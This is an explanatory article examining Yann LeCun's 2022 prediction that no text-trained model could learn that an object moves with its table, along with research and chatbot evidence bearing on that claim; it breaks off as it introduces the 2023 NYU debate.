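# Yann LeCun's claim that a language model could never learn that an object moves with its table

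## What LeCun said in January 2022

In January 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that an AI system trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this fact, which is obvious to any person. Within about a year chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object, and critics have since cited the remark as a failed prediction about AI.

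According to Brown University (2026), LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, which many regard as the Nobel Prize of computer science, for developing convolutional neural networks. Much of modern computer vision is based on this technique. When he made the remark, he was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He is still a professor there and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, an AI startup.

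### Language models and world models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict words. In the training procedure Quanta Magazine (2022) described, an algorithm gives the network the first few words of a sentence, has it predict the next one, and repeats this across a massive amount of internet text. The network outputs a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that the right word scores higher next time. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next word.

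Researchers call this self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts a hidden part of its data from the part it can see. LeCun championed the approach. He and his colleague Ishan Misra described it in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), using the example "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna". They wrote that to fill the blanks well, a system must learn that lions or cheetahs can chase antelope or wildebeest, and that cats chase mice in the kitchen, not the savanna. This is knowledge about animals as well as grammar, so LeCun accepted that predicting words can teach a model something about the world.

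The best-known LLM in early 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3. It had learned from text alone, and it wrote well enough that Rees (2022), in *Non-Human Words*, treated it as a challenge to the modern idea that only humans have language. Most people had never used an LLM. LLMs came to wide public attention only in late 2022, according to Communications of the ACM, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT.

LeCun's own hopes rested on a different kind of system, a world model. He defines it, in a remark that Brown University quotes, as a system that takes the current state of the world and an action you imagine taking, and predicts the next state. In symbols:

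s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state at time t, a(t) is the action, and f is the model. In practice the model has to allow for several possible next states, because the world is only partly predictable. In the table example, the state is an object on a table, the action is a push, and in the next state both the object and the table have moved.

World models matter to LeCun because they let an agent predict the result of an action without taking it. His favourite illustration is a learner driving next to a cliff. The learner already knows that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over, so never has to try it. A system that learns purely by trial and error, with no model of the world, would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times before learning not to.

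### The remark about the table

LeCun gave the table example in an interview with the AI researcher Lex Fridman, released on YouTube on 22 January 2022 as episode 258 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The example comes about 58 minutes in, after a technical discussion of how to train networks to recognise images. Fridman asked how far such methods could go. LeCun replied that they could go very far if someone could make them work on video. He said a system that learned to predict what happens next in a video would be on a path to some level of physical common sense, the everyday knowledge of how objects move, rest and fall.

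LeCun thought that learning how the world works through a "high throughput channel like vision" was a necessary step towards real artificial intelligence. He did not think anyone could make a machine intelligent purely from text, because text contains a tiny amount of information about the world compared with what we need to know. He said people had spent 30 years trying to write the facts down, and he thought the effort was "basically hopeless". He was referring to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand (the automatic transcript has "the site project").

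LeCun used a table as an example of what language models would miss. If you put an object on a table and push the table, he said, it is "completely obvious" that the object will go with it. He added (58:41), "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He said that a machine trained on text, however powerful ("your GPT 5000 or whatever it is"), is "never going to learn about this", and repeated that the information is not in any text.

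LeCun applied the words "I believe" only to his claim about what text contains. He did not hedge his prediction about machines, and by saying "GPT 5000" he ruled out the obvious reply that a bigger model might succeed. GPT-3 was then the latest in OpenAI's numbered series, so he was allowing for a model thousands of versions later. This was an unusually risky prediction about a technology that was improving every year.

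Fridman did not dispute LeCun's claim about what text contains. He suggested that something like 10 million hand-written facts might still give a machine a head start, as a parent guides a child, though he granted that nobody needs a parent to tell them that a smartphone (LeCun had said only "an object") moves with the table. LeCun answered that a cat knows this too. Fridman attributed that to evolution, but LeCun said cats learned it, as we did. Cats have no language, so if LeCun is right about them, an animal can learn that objects move with their tables without being told. This would not show that words are useless for learning it. That conclusion needs a separate argument, and the one LeCun offered here was his claim about what text contains.

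### What LeCun was not objecting to

The rest of the interview shows that LeCun supported machine learning, and prediction as a way to learn, though people who know only the clip about the table could easily take him for a sceptic. Near the start he said that babies acquire an enormous amount of background knowledge in their first months, mostly by watching, since they can hardly act on the world yet. He suggested that this knowledge may be the basis of common sense, and he presented self-supervised learning as an attempt to reproduce the process in machines. He called filling in the blanks "our best shot at the moment", though he was unsure whether it would lead to human-level intelligence or only to the level of a cat.

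Part of his case was a rough count of how much information a system gets from each example. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, it occasionally gets a single number as a score. In supervised learning it gets a label. For ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, each label carries at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or a little under 10. A system that predicts the next stretch of a video can check its prediction against the whole stretch, which contains vastly more information. The same reasoning favours text prediction over labels, and LeCun said that approach had been "unbelievably successful" in language.

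He did criticize how language models of the day filled gaps. When several words were missing, the network scored each gap independently, so choosing "cheetah" for one gap did not make the smaller prey that cheetahs hunt more likely in the other. But he called this a simplification for which "you don't pay too much of a price", and he did not mention it when he discussed the table example. He was just as relaxed about the common criticism that such systems do "just statistics", and said it was quite possible that intelligence is just statistics of a particular kind. He was interested in how a machine could learn models that explain what causes what.

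LeCun said the most intelligent existing AI systems lacked the common sense of a house cat, which has about 800 million neurons. About 67 minutes in, Fridman asked whether YouTube holds enough raw data to learn how to be a cat. LeCun thought it did, given some selection of the right videos, but he acknowledged that nobody had yet gotten a machine to learn about the visual world just from watching video. He said this was because a network can score every word in a dictionary but cannot list every possible next frame.

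LeCun accepted that large networks can learn a great deal by predicting, but he thought video contained the physics of everyday objects and text did not. A month later, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) presented his research plan along the same lines. It described common sense as a collection of world models that indicate what is likely, plausible or impossible. It proposed that machines acquire these models largely by observation, using JEPA, a network design that predicts abstract representations of a scene instead of its pixels.

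### The same view in 2019 and later in 2022

LeCun had said something similar in 2019, in an earlier conversation with Fridman (*Yann LeCun*, Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 36). He said machines would not really understand language without some grounding, meaning a connection between words and perception of the world. He suggested that watching videos might be enough without a robot body, if combined with a lot of language and perhaps some practice in virtual environments.

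LeCun explained grounding with a well-known pair of sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. With "small" in place of "big", "it" means the suitcase. LeCun said readers can tell the difference because they know what trophies and suitcases are and that big things do not fit inside small ones. He doubted that anyone could learn everything of this sort from being told about it, and said there are many things that "will never appear in text and that you can't really infer".

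The second half of that phrase is important, and the 2022 remark has no counterpart to it. People often infer unstated facts from what they read, and a model that can do the same could learn facts that the text leaves out. LeCun addressed this possibility in 2019, though only to deny it. He was also more cautious then than in 2022, when he said "never". It was "not clear" to him in 2019 that language could carry enough information about how the world works, and he said a system that had read everything "still may not have enough".

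The longest statement of the view from this period is *AI and the limits of language*, published in the magazine *Noema* in August 2022. LeCun wrote it with Jacob Browning, a postdoctoral researcher at New York University who works on the philosophy of AI, shortly after a Google engineer had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA to be a person. Browning and LeCun argued that the problem lies in language more than in the AI. Language works well for naming separate objects, their properties and the relations between them, but poorly for conveying concrete detail such as irregular shapes, the motion of objects or the working of a complicated mechanism. People get by with it because they share a great deal of understanding that they never put into words. A system that has only the words, the two wrote, gets a small part of human knowledge "through a tiny bottleneck".

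Browning and LeCun claim here only that language struggles to describe motion, which is much weaker than LeCun's January claim that a particular fact about motion appears in no text. They also conceded that next-word prediction brings "some genuine understanding", because a model has to work out jokes, word problems and logic puzzles to predict how they end. They called this understanding shallow and compared it to that of students who repeat jargon they have not grasped. They wrote that a model might explain long division but be unable to do it.

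They were as categorical about the larger question as LeCun had been about the table: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", even if its training ran until the heat death of the universe. Some of their evidence was about the models of 2022 and not about language. They noted, for example, that LLMs had the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph. Engineers have since raised this limit on how much a model can take in at once, and it has no bearing on what text contains.

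The essay's claim is also harder to test than the podcast remark. A correct answer to the table question contradicts what LeCun said in January, but Browning and LeCun could accept it as another case of shallow understanding and ask whether the model can use the knowledge.

### Three claims that are easy to merge

LeCun's minute on the podcast contains three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

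LeCun's absence claim is that nobody has written down that an object on a table moves with the table. If he meant that no text explains this explicitly, one sentence in one book would refute him. But he also said that the *information* is missing from every text, which is a much stronger claim. A reader could work out the rule from a story in which a waiter wheels a trolley across a room and the plates arrive with it, even if the story never states the rule.

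The learning claim is that no text-only model, however large, will ever learn the fact. This follows from the absence claim only if a model cannot infer the fact from other things people have written. LeCun stated that step in 2019 but left it out in 2022. Testing the learning claim requires a text-only model, because a multimodal model also trains on images or video and may have learned about tables from those, as LeCun would expect. A model that repeats an answer from its training data has also not necessarily learned how tables behave.

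The human-level claim is that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence. LeCun made this claim first in the interview and used the table to illustrate it. Browning and LeCun defended it in August. The learning claim implies the human-level claim, since a machine that could never learn what happens to a cup on a moving table would lack something every adult knows. But a text-only model could learn all about tables and still fall short of people in many other ways. Showing that one has learned this would therefore refute the learning claim but leave the human-level claim open, though LeCun would need another example to illustrate it.

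## The argument that text leaves out everyday physics

Put together, LeCun's three claims form an argument. It needs the step about inference that he left out in 2022, which is number 2 here:

1. No text states that an object on a table moves with the table.
2. A model cannot learn from text what no text states, however large the model is.
3. So a text-only model will never learn that the object moves.
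4. People know a vast number of facts like this one, so text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence.

Most of the weight rests on the step about learning (2).

### Why people rarely write down the obvious

LeCun was right that people leave obvious things out when they write. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports that about a trillion words of web text contained "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. The text also described people as late 15 times as often as on time. A program that used these counts to estimate how often things happen would rank murder as more common than breathing.

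The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who said that speakers tell listeners as much as they need and no more. People don't write, for example, "I paid for the book and then I owned it". Gordon and Van Durme also suggested that some basic knowledge never gets stated in text, perhaps because people are born with it or learn it by handling things before they can talk. Their examples include the facts that solid objects keep their shape and that people can't walk through walls. LeCun's example of an object moving with its table would fit on that list.

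Still, some texts do explain what happens to the object. In a standard exercise in introductory mechanics, students work out how hard a truck can accelerate before a crate on its bed starts to slip, and the solution explains why the crate moves with the truck at all. Explanations of the tablecloth trick cover why the plates stay put when someone whips the cloth away and why a slow pull would bring them along. In sea stories, cups slide across the table when the ship rolls.

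Most of these texts are about exceptions, as reporting bias would lead you to expect, but exceptions also imply the rule. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the word "but" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, the tablecloth trick is impressive only because plates normally move with the cloth.

Reporting bias misled early language models. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik and colleagues (2021) asked people for the typical colours of everyday objects and compared their answers with those of models. Small models did about as well as counting which colour word most often came before the object's name. That method is poor because "green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana".

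Larger models did much better on the same test. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that, for objects with one typical colour, word counts gave the right colour 44% of the time. A GPT-3 model with roughly 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 54%, and the largest GPT-3 got 82%. The largest model's answers were also closer to people's judgments than to the word counts. It may have read the right colours in longer passages, which the counts did not cover, but the larger model clearly learned more of these obvious facts from text.

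Size does not always help, though. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained on images with captions. People who caption a picture of a boy throwing a ball don't add that the ball will fall. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one huge collection described where things were in relation to each other. Open models scored 54 points below people on average in tests of space, time, counting and negation. More data and bigger models did not close the gap, but captions that annotators wrote to include such details helped. Adding pictures therefore does not remove reporting bias if the captions leave out the same things.

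### How a word predictor could infer the fact

Suppose the training data includes this story: "Anna put her tea on the trolley in the kitchen and wheeled the trolley into the garden. An hour later the tea was still in the..." The next word is "garden". The story doesn't describe the tea moving, but a model that represents the tea as moving with the trolley will predict the word better.

Training penalises a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If that word is "garden", a model that gives "kitchen" and "garden" 0.5 each gets a penalty of 0.69. A model that keeps track of the tea might give "garden" 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. Memorising every case for 100 objects, 50 things to carry them and 200 places would mean storing a million combinations. One rule, that things move with whatever they rest on, covers them all.

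However, a simpler rule may work nearly as well. A model could learn to answer with the last place mentioned, which gives "garden" here but fails if Anna walks into the garden without the trolley. Training a model to predict text favors representing the situation only to the extent that shortcuts like this fail.

Models can also learn from what people don't write. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models are better at telling possible events from impossible ones than likely events from unlikely ones, because impossible events rarely appear in text. One such impossible event is a cup hanging in mid-air after its table has moved away.

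Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argued that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and that a model could learn these relations from text. Whether networks actually learn them is an empirical question.

### Evidence that models learn unstated structure

Early experiments tested models that are now very old. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) made small text grids of zeros containing a single 1, and labelled each with a word for the position of the 1, such as "left". After 20 examples, GPT-3 had to label a new grid. It was right 45% of the time, against 16% for guessing among the six words. To test whether it was remembering similar grids from the web, they swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", and of the other pairs. GPT-3 still got 44%. When they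 scrambled the words at random, its accuracy fell to 16%. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how these words relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to match them to positions. The smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing.

A more direct test of the step about learning used the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares played. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network was not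 just repeating memorised games.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to identify what was on each square. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network and about 26% on an untrained one. When the researchers altered the activity to flip one disc on this internal board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. The game records don't include which discs are black or white at a given moment. The network had learned to track this anyway and used it to predict moves, so a model can learn things that aren't stated in its data.

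Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on enough games, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to between 3% and 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row. However, ordinary writing is much less complete than Othello records, which follow exact rules and include every move.

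In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2, a text-only model trained on ordinary writing. A linear probe accounted for 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude among places the probe had not trained on, but only 36% for places within New York City. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a newer method that also found representations of time and space in the smallest Llama 2. But writers often state where cities are, and Gurnee and Tegmark cautioned that a map is not a causal model of how things change.

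### Accurate predictions without Newton's law

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, even for systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When the researchers ran the same search on the outputs of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law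 every time.

They also found a weakness in Othello models. When they trained one to draw the board, the board it drew often had some discs wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains part of why the earlier planet experiment failed. The first team had represented each coordinate with one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu's team gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Given the last 100 positions, the transformer represented the dimensions of the ellipse, much as Kepler described orbits. Given only the last two, it represented the gravitational force almost exactly. The transformer that fitted ellipses made better predictions,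 so training for accurate prediction alone did not favor learning the force.

This is evidence against the idea that prediction automatically yields physical laws, but it does not show that text is the problem. The planet models trained on positions, which a camera could record, so a system that learned from video, as LeCun wanted, could fail in the same way. The table example also requires much less than Newton's law. LeCun credited cats, which don't know that law, with knowing that objects move with their tables.

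### What knowing about the table involves

The rule that the object moves with the table has exceptions, and they show the difference between repeating a sentence and understanding the situation. Friction is the only thing that pulls the object along. If the object has mass m and the table accelerates at a, friction must supply a force of ma to keep the two together. The most it can supply is μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of grip, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The mass cancels, so the object keeps up only while

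a ≤ μg

If the coefficient of static friction between a cup and a table is 0.4, the cup moves with the table up to an acceleration of about 3.9 metres per second squared. Someone who takes half a second to get the table moving at half a metre per second accelerates it at 1 metre per second squared, so the cup stays in place on the table. If someone yanks the table at 6 metres per second squared, the cup slips. If the coefficient drops to 0.3 once the cup is sliding, then after 0.3 seconds the table has moved 27 centimetres and the cup 13.

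The shape of the object matters too. A bottle that is 6 centimetres across, with its centre of mass 12 centimetres up, starts to tip when the table accelerates at about 2.5 metres per second squared, before it would slip. A ball rolls and doesn't keep up with the table, even if you push the table gently.

A model that has only memorised "the object moves with the table" will be right about the cup but wrong about the ball. A model with a working understanding of the situation will also predict when the cup stays behind. But text can convey all of this, since every formula in this example is in ordinary textbooks.

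The table is therefore a poor example of what text leaves out. Browning and LeCun themselves say that language handles relations between objects well, and "on the table" is such a relation. Language does worse with complicated movements. Writing that a waiter carried a full tray across a crowded room is easy, but describing how to do it is very hard. In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) went further and argued that real knowledge requires acting and making mistakes, which would also rule out learning everything from video. These reasons support the step about human-level intelligence (4) better than the table does.

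### Do people have world models?

In 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about whether better answers would show that a model understands the world. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published questions that GPT-3 failed. Alexander tried six of them on a newer version, and it got four right. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that bigger models had just seen more examples of how people use words and still lacked "cognitive models of the world". Alexander had also retested only questions the old version got wrong, so he couldn't have seen whether the new one had gotten worse at others. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in physical reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

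On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander turned down the bet because he expected Marcus to win. But he doubted that people have world models in Marcus's sense either. He thought people have messy patterns of thought that come close to a formal model when they work well. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. Yet nobody would say that a five-year-old lacks the part of the mind that models the world. Alexander gave larger models about a 50% chance of reaching human reasoning.

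The planet model illustrates Marcus's worry, since it applied a different law to each sample. Alexander's reply applies better to the table example. Most people who carry coffee safely every day could not write down a ≤ μg, but we still say they know how cups behave because their expectations hold up with new cups and new tables. It seems fair to judge a language model the same way.

Alexander also complained that Marcus could not name a specific kind of reasoning problem that GPT models would never solve, but LeCun had named one earlier that year.

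## How language models have answered the question since

Anyone with a chatbot could check LeCun's prediction by typing in the question, but the evidence on this exact question is informal. The best-known example is a post on X from 19 May 2023 by a user called YaBoyFathoM. Aschenbrenner (2024) linked to it in *Situational Awareness* as proof that LeCun had been wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI, and his essay argues that AI could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher by 2027.

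### Aschenbrenner's footnote

Aschenbrenner argues more broadly that sceptics keep naming things that deep learning (the use of large neural networks) will never do, and soon turn out to be wrong. LeCun is the first example in a footnote to the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. According to Aschenbrenner, LeCun predicted in 2022 that not even GPT-5000 could reason about "physical interactions with the real world", and GPT-4 could do so easily a year later.

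That is a much broader claim than the one about the table. Reasoning about physical interactions includes stacking, pouring, balancing and breaking things, and a model could get the table right and all of those wrong. LeCun offered the table as one case among a vast number, so the broader wording isn't unfair to him, but a chatbot's answer about a table can't show that it handles the rest with ease. People broadened the claim further as they repeated it. One online summary of the essay said LeCun had falsely predicted that deep learning would plateau. In the interview, he had said that learning by prediction could go very far if someone made it work on video.

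Aschenbrenner also gave no prompt, no answer and no number of attempts. Other examples in the chapter have better support. The economist Bryan Caplan saw GPT-3.5 get a D on his midterm exam in January 2023 and bet that no AI would get an A before 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% in mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024, although its creators had doubted that larger models alone would get far. These cases show that people underestimated deep learning, but not how often sceptics are wrong, since Aschenbrenner listed only failed predictions. They also aren't evidence about what text contains.

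### Vases, eggs and gears

In *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research*, Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues (2023) at the Honda Research Institute asked ChatGPT a question similar to LeCun's, but about pushing a vase that is standing on a table rather than pushing the table itself. Novels, insurance claims and parenting advice often describe vases that someone knocked over, but people have little reason to mention a vase that moves along with its table. The Honda question therefore avoids the gap in text that LeCun was talking about.

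In a more revealing task, from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 for a stable way to stack a laptop, a book, a bottle, a nail and nine eggs. As Heaven (2023) recounts in *Large language models aren’t people*, GPT-4 proposed laying the laptop on top of the eggs, where its flat, rigid surface would support the next layer. This is sensible, because if the laptop weighs 1.8 kilograms and the eggs share the load evenly, each one carries 200 grams, which an egg can easily bear. The mix of objects is also odd enough that GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied the answer.

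The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell then tried a different set of objects: a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. GPT-4 suggested sticking the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on the toothpick and balancing the full glass on the marshmallow. It warned that the stack might not be very stable. A better answer would have put the heavy glass low and the marshmallow near the top. So in early 2023 the same model could stack one unfamiliar set of objects sensibly and fail badly with another, and seeing only one of the two answers would have given someone the wrong idea of it.

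LeCun set a puzzle of his own in 2023, about gears arranged in a circle so that each one meshes with the gears on either side. Gears that mesh turn in opposite directions. Write +1 for clockwise and −1 for anticlockwise, and the direction flips sign at each step around the circle. After n steps you are back at the first gear, so its direction d has to satisfy

d = (−1)ⁿd

This is possible only if n is even, so a ring of six gears turns but a ring of seven jams. In an odd ring, you can give each gear a direction and not notice the conflict until you compare the last gear with the first.

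Two rules of logic and some care are enough to solve the puzzle, though it sounds like a test of physical understanding. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) tested models that take both images and text, and found them highly accurate on gears and conveyor belts but weaker on pulley systems. Its explanation is that a gear problem reduces to a diagram with simple rules, such as that neighbouring gears turn opposite ways and smaller gears turn faster. The table example is similar. "Whatever is on the table goes where the table goes" is one rule about two objects, and physics is needed mostly for the exceptions. The egg problem is a harder test of the kind of knowledge LeCun had in mind, because it requires thinking about weight, shape and fragility together.

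### Failures that newer models fixed

Some of GPT-3's failures closely resembled the table example. Marcus and Davis (2020) told it that someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and asked where the clothes were. GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." To answer, it needed only to keep track of where an object was after someone moved it. In another story, a lawyer finds a stain on his suit trousers, and GPT-3 has him go to court in his bathing suit.

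Newer models soon solved such examples. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander described a cycle in which critics find simple tasks that a model fails, a bigger model solves them, and the critics find slightly less trivial ones. GPT-2, for instance, had counted two trophies on a table plus one more as five. The 2023 post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 correctly answered a later round of Marcus's trick prompts. Marcus had already replied to this kind of evidence in 2022, arguing that engineers had fixed some of the examples but that the general problems, including physical reasoning and keeping track of objects, remained.

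Both descriptions fit the facts up to that point, and the post on GPT-4 proposed a way to tell them apart. Its author asked Marcus for new prompts that would make GPT-4 look dumb, most of which would still work on GPT-5. A failure that survives several generations of models is much better evidence of something missing than one that disappears with the next release, and LeCun had expected models to keep failing his own example for thousands of releases.

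Still, a chatbot could get a famous question wrong even when the answer was widely available online. In an online discussion, Ernest Davis and Vijay Saraswat argued over ChatGPT's response to the sentence about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase, which LeCun had used in 2019. Davis had entered the question almost word for word as the computer scientist Hector Levesque had published it 11 years earlier. ChatGPT got it wrong on his first attempt, though he thought the question probably appeared several times in the training data. Saraswat reworded it and got correct answers, but one came with a nonsensical explanation, that the suitcase must be too small because the sentence doesn't mention its size.

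Davis took this as good though not decisive evidence that ChatGPT's grasp of size and containers was unreliable. Saraswat thought the answers depended on cues in each prompt, and that one exchange established nothing about what ChatGPT understands. Another participant, Leon Bottou, questioned why anyone expected right answers, since the model had learned from conversations and would talk like a bad student to someone looking for one. Davis replied that people expect the correct answer by default, just as they do when they ask Alexa for a sports score. That seems right for judging a product, but Saraswat's rewording matters more to LeCun's claim than Davis allowed. LeCun said that a model could never acquire the knowledge, and a model that shows it only under some wordings has still acquired it.

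### How much one answer shows

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If a model is right with probability p each time, it gets n attempts in a row right with probability pⁿ. A single screenshot of a right answer is therefore weak evidence, since even a model that is right only 5% of the time has a 5% chance of producing one. Ten right answers out of ten are strong evidence that p is at least about 0.74, because a worse model would get all ten right less than 5% of the time. Showing that p is at least 0.95 by the same standard takes 59 right answers out of 59.

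Asking one question 59 times would show only that the model can answer that question. A better method is to change the situation so that the right answer changes too. Heaven describes an example from research on whether GPT-3 could work out what people believe. The psychologist Michal Kosinski told GPT-3 about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. GPT-3 correctly completed one sentence about what was in the bag and another about what Sam believed was in it. Then the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, or so that Sam couldn't read, and GPT-3 got Sam's beliefs wrong.

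The table example should be varied in the same way. The cup could be on the floor next to the table or hang from the ceiling just above it, or the table could be bolted down. In each case, the cup stays where it is when you push the table. A model that has only learned to associate "push the table" with "the object moves" will fail several of these variations, while a person will hardly notice that they are harder.

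Even a long list of such questions leaves out part of the problem, because whoever writes them has already turned the scene into words. Mitchell made this point about another test, in which the psychologist Taylor Webb took a visual puzzle about finding the pattern in a grid of shapes and rewrote it as sequences of numbers. GPT-3 solved many of the abstract problems he gave it. Mitchell liked the study but said that solving the number version isn't the same as solving the visual one. Similarly, a model asked about "a cup on a table" is told that there are two objects and that one rests on the other, while a robot in a kitchen has to find that out for itself. But LeCun's prediction was about whether a machine could learn the fact from text, and a test in words is fair for that.

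### Whether the models had already read the answer

Marcus advised people never to test GPT models with well-known examples word for word, because the examples are almost certainly in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Aschenbrenner dismissed this worry for the exams that GPT-4 passed, arguing that AI companies need good measurements and work hard to keep test questions out of the training data. But the engineer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 on the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten later ones. OpenAI had checked its exams for text that also appeared in the training data, though Heaven points out that the data could still have included similar questions that didn't match exactly.

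The dates support LeCun's critics. GPT-4's main training data ended in 2021, and the interview came out in January 2022. When people asked GPT-4 the table question in 2023, it could not have learned the answer from the interview or the argument about it, at least in that stage of training. If the answer was in that data, it was in text written before LeCun said that no such text existed.

If a text-only model from that period reliably answers the question and its variations, LeCun was wrong in at least one of his claims, even if the model's training data was contaminated. If some text in that data explained what happens to the object, he was wrong about what people have written. If none did, the model worked the fact out from other text, and he was wrong about what a model can learn.

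Later models may have learned the answer from LeCun himself if they were trained on the transcript of the interview, in which he says the object will go with the table. Researchers also write down obvious facts on purpose. Joublin and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT's training data included ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. LeCun had called the effort to write such facts down basically hopeless as a route to intelligence, but language models can still be trained on the results.

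### The text-only condition

Aschenbrenner credited GPT-4 with the right answer, but a correct answer from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is stronger evidence against LeCun's claim, even though GPT-4 was the more capable model. GPT-3.5 worked with text alone. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design, but as Joublin and colleagues note, the model takes images as well as text, so it may have learned about tables from pictures.

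Even GPT-3.5 learned from more than raw text. After the main training, its developers trained it further on smaller sets of examples that people had prepared, and people rated its answers. Someone could in principle have taught it about tables at that stage. That would hardly support LeCun's claim, though, because he argued that words cannot convey this information, and the examples are also words.

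Much stronger text-only models now exist, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, but they may have learned the answer from the internet, where people had been discussing LeCun's table for years. To test the claim on them, someone would have to invent new variations, with unusual objects and some cases where the object stays behind, and keep them off the internet until after the test.

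### Broader tests

GPT-3.5 did poorly on one test of everyday knowledge. *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) gave it three objects at a time and asked which was least like the other two. Guessing would score 33%, and the best achievable score was 92%. The paper concluded that GPT-3.5 "doesn't really get this task" and suggested that young children might do better. Given an aardvark, a branch and an outlet, GPT-3.5 began by separating the animal from the two inanimate objects. That is reasonable, but so is separating the outlet from the two natural things. The test measures how closely a model's similarity judgments match people's, so a model could do badly on it and still correctly predict that an object moves with its table.

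*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists many problems with language models' physical knowledge. In the studies it cites, models made mistakes about the size, weight or softness of objects, relations such as "above" and "inside", gravity and force, and what people can do with an object. Most of these studies date from 2021 to 2024, so the models they tested are now several generations old. The studies do show that a model could be right about the table and still be wrong about many equally ordinary things.

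The survey attributes the failures largely to limits "inherent to the text modality", which is close to LeCun's own view. But one remedy it describes is further training on text that spells out the properties of objects, their positions and the laws of physics. If that works, the failures come from what people leave out of their writing, and more explicit text can fix them, much as more explicit captions helped the models Kamath and colleagues studied.

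## LeCun's replies and later positions, 2023 to 2026

LeCun doesn't appear to have publicly answered the people who pointed out that chatbots get the table question right. He continued to criticize language models more broadly, but with new arguments. By 2026 he mainly objected to how LLMs work, whether or not they are trained on text alone.

### The New York University debate

On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, LeCun took part in a public debate at New York University, organised by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. The center's announcement, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, listed him among the speakers who would answer yes.

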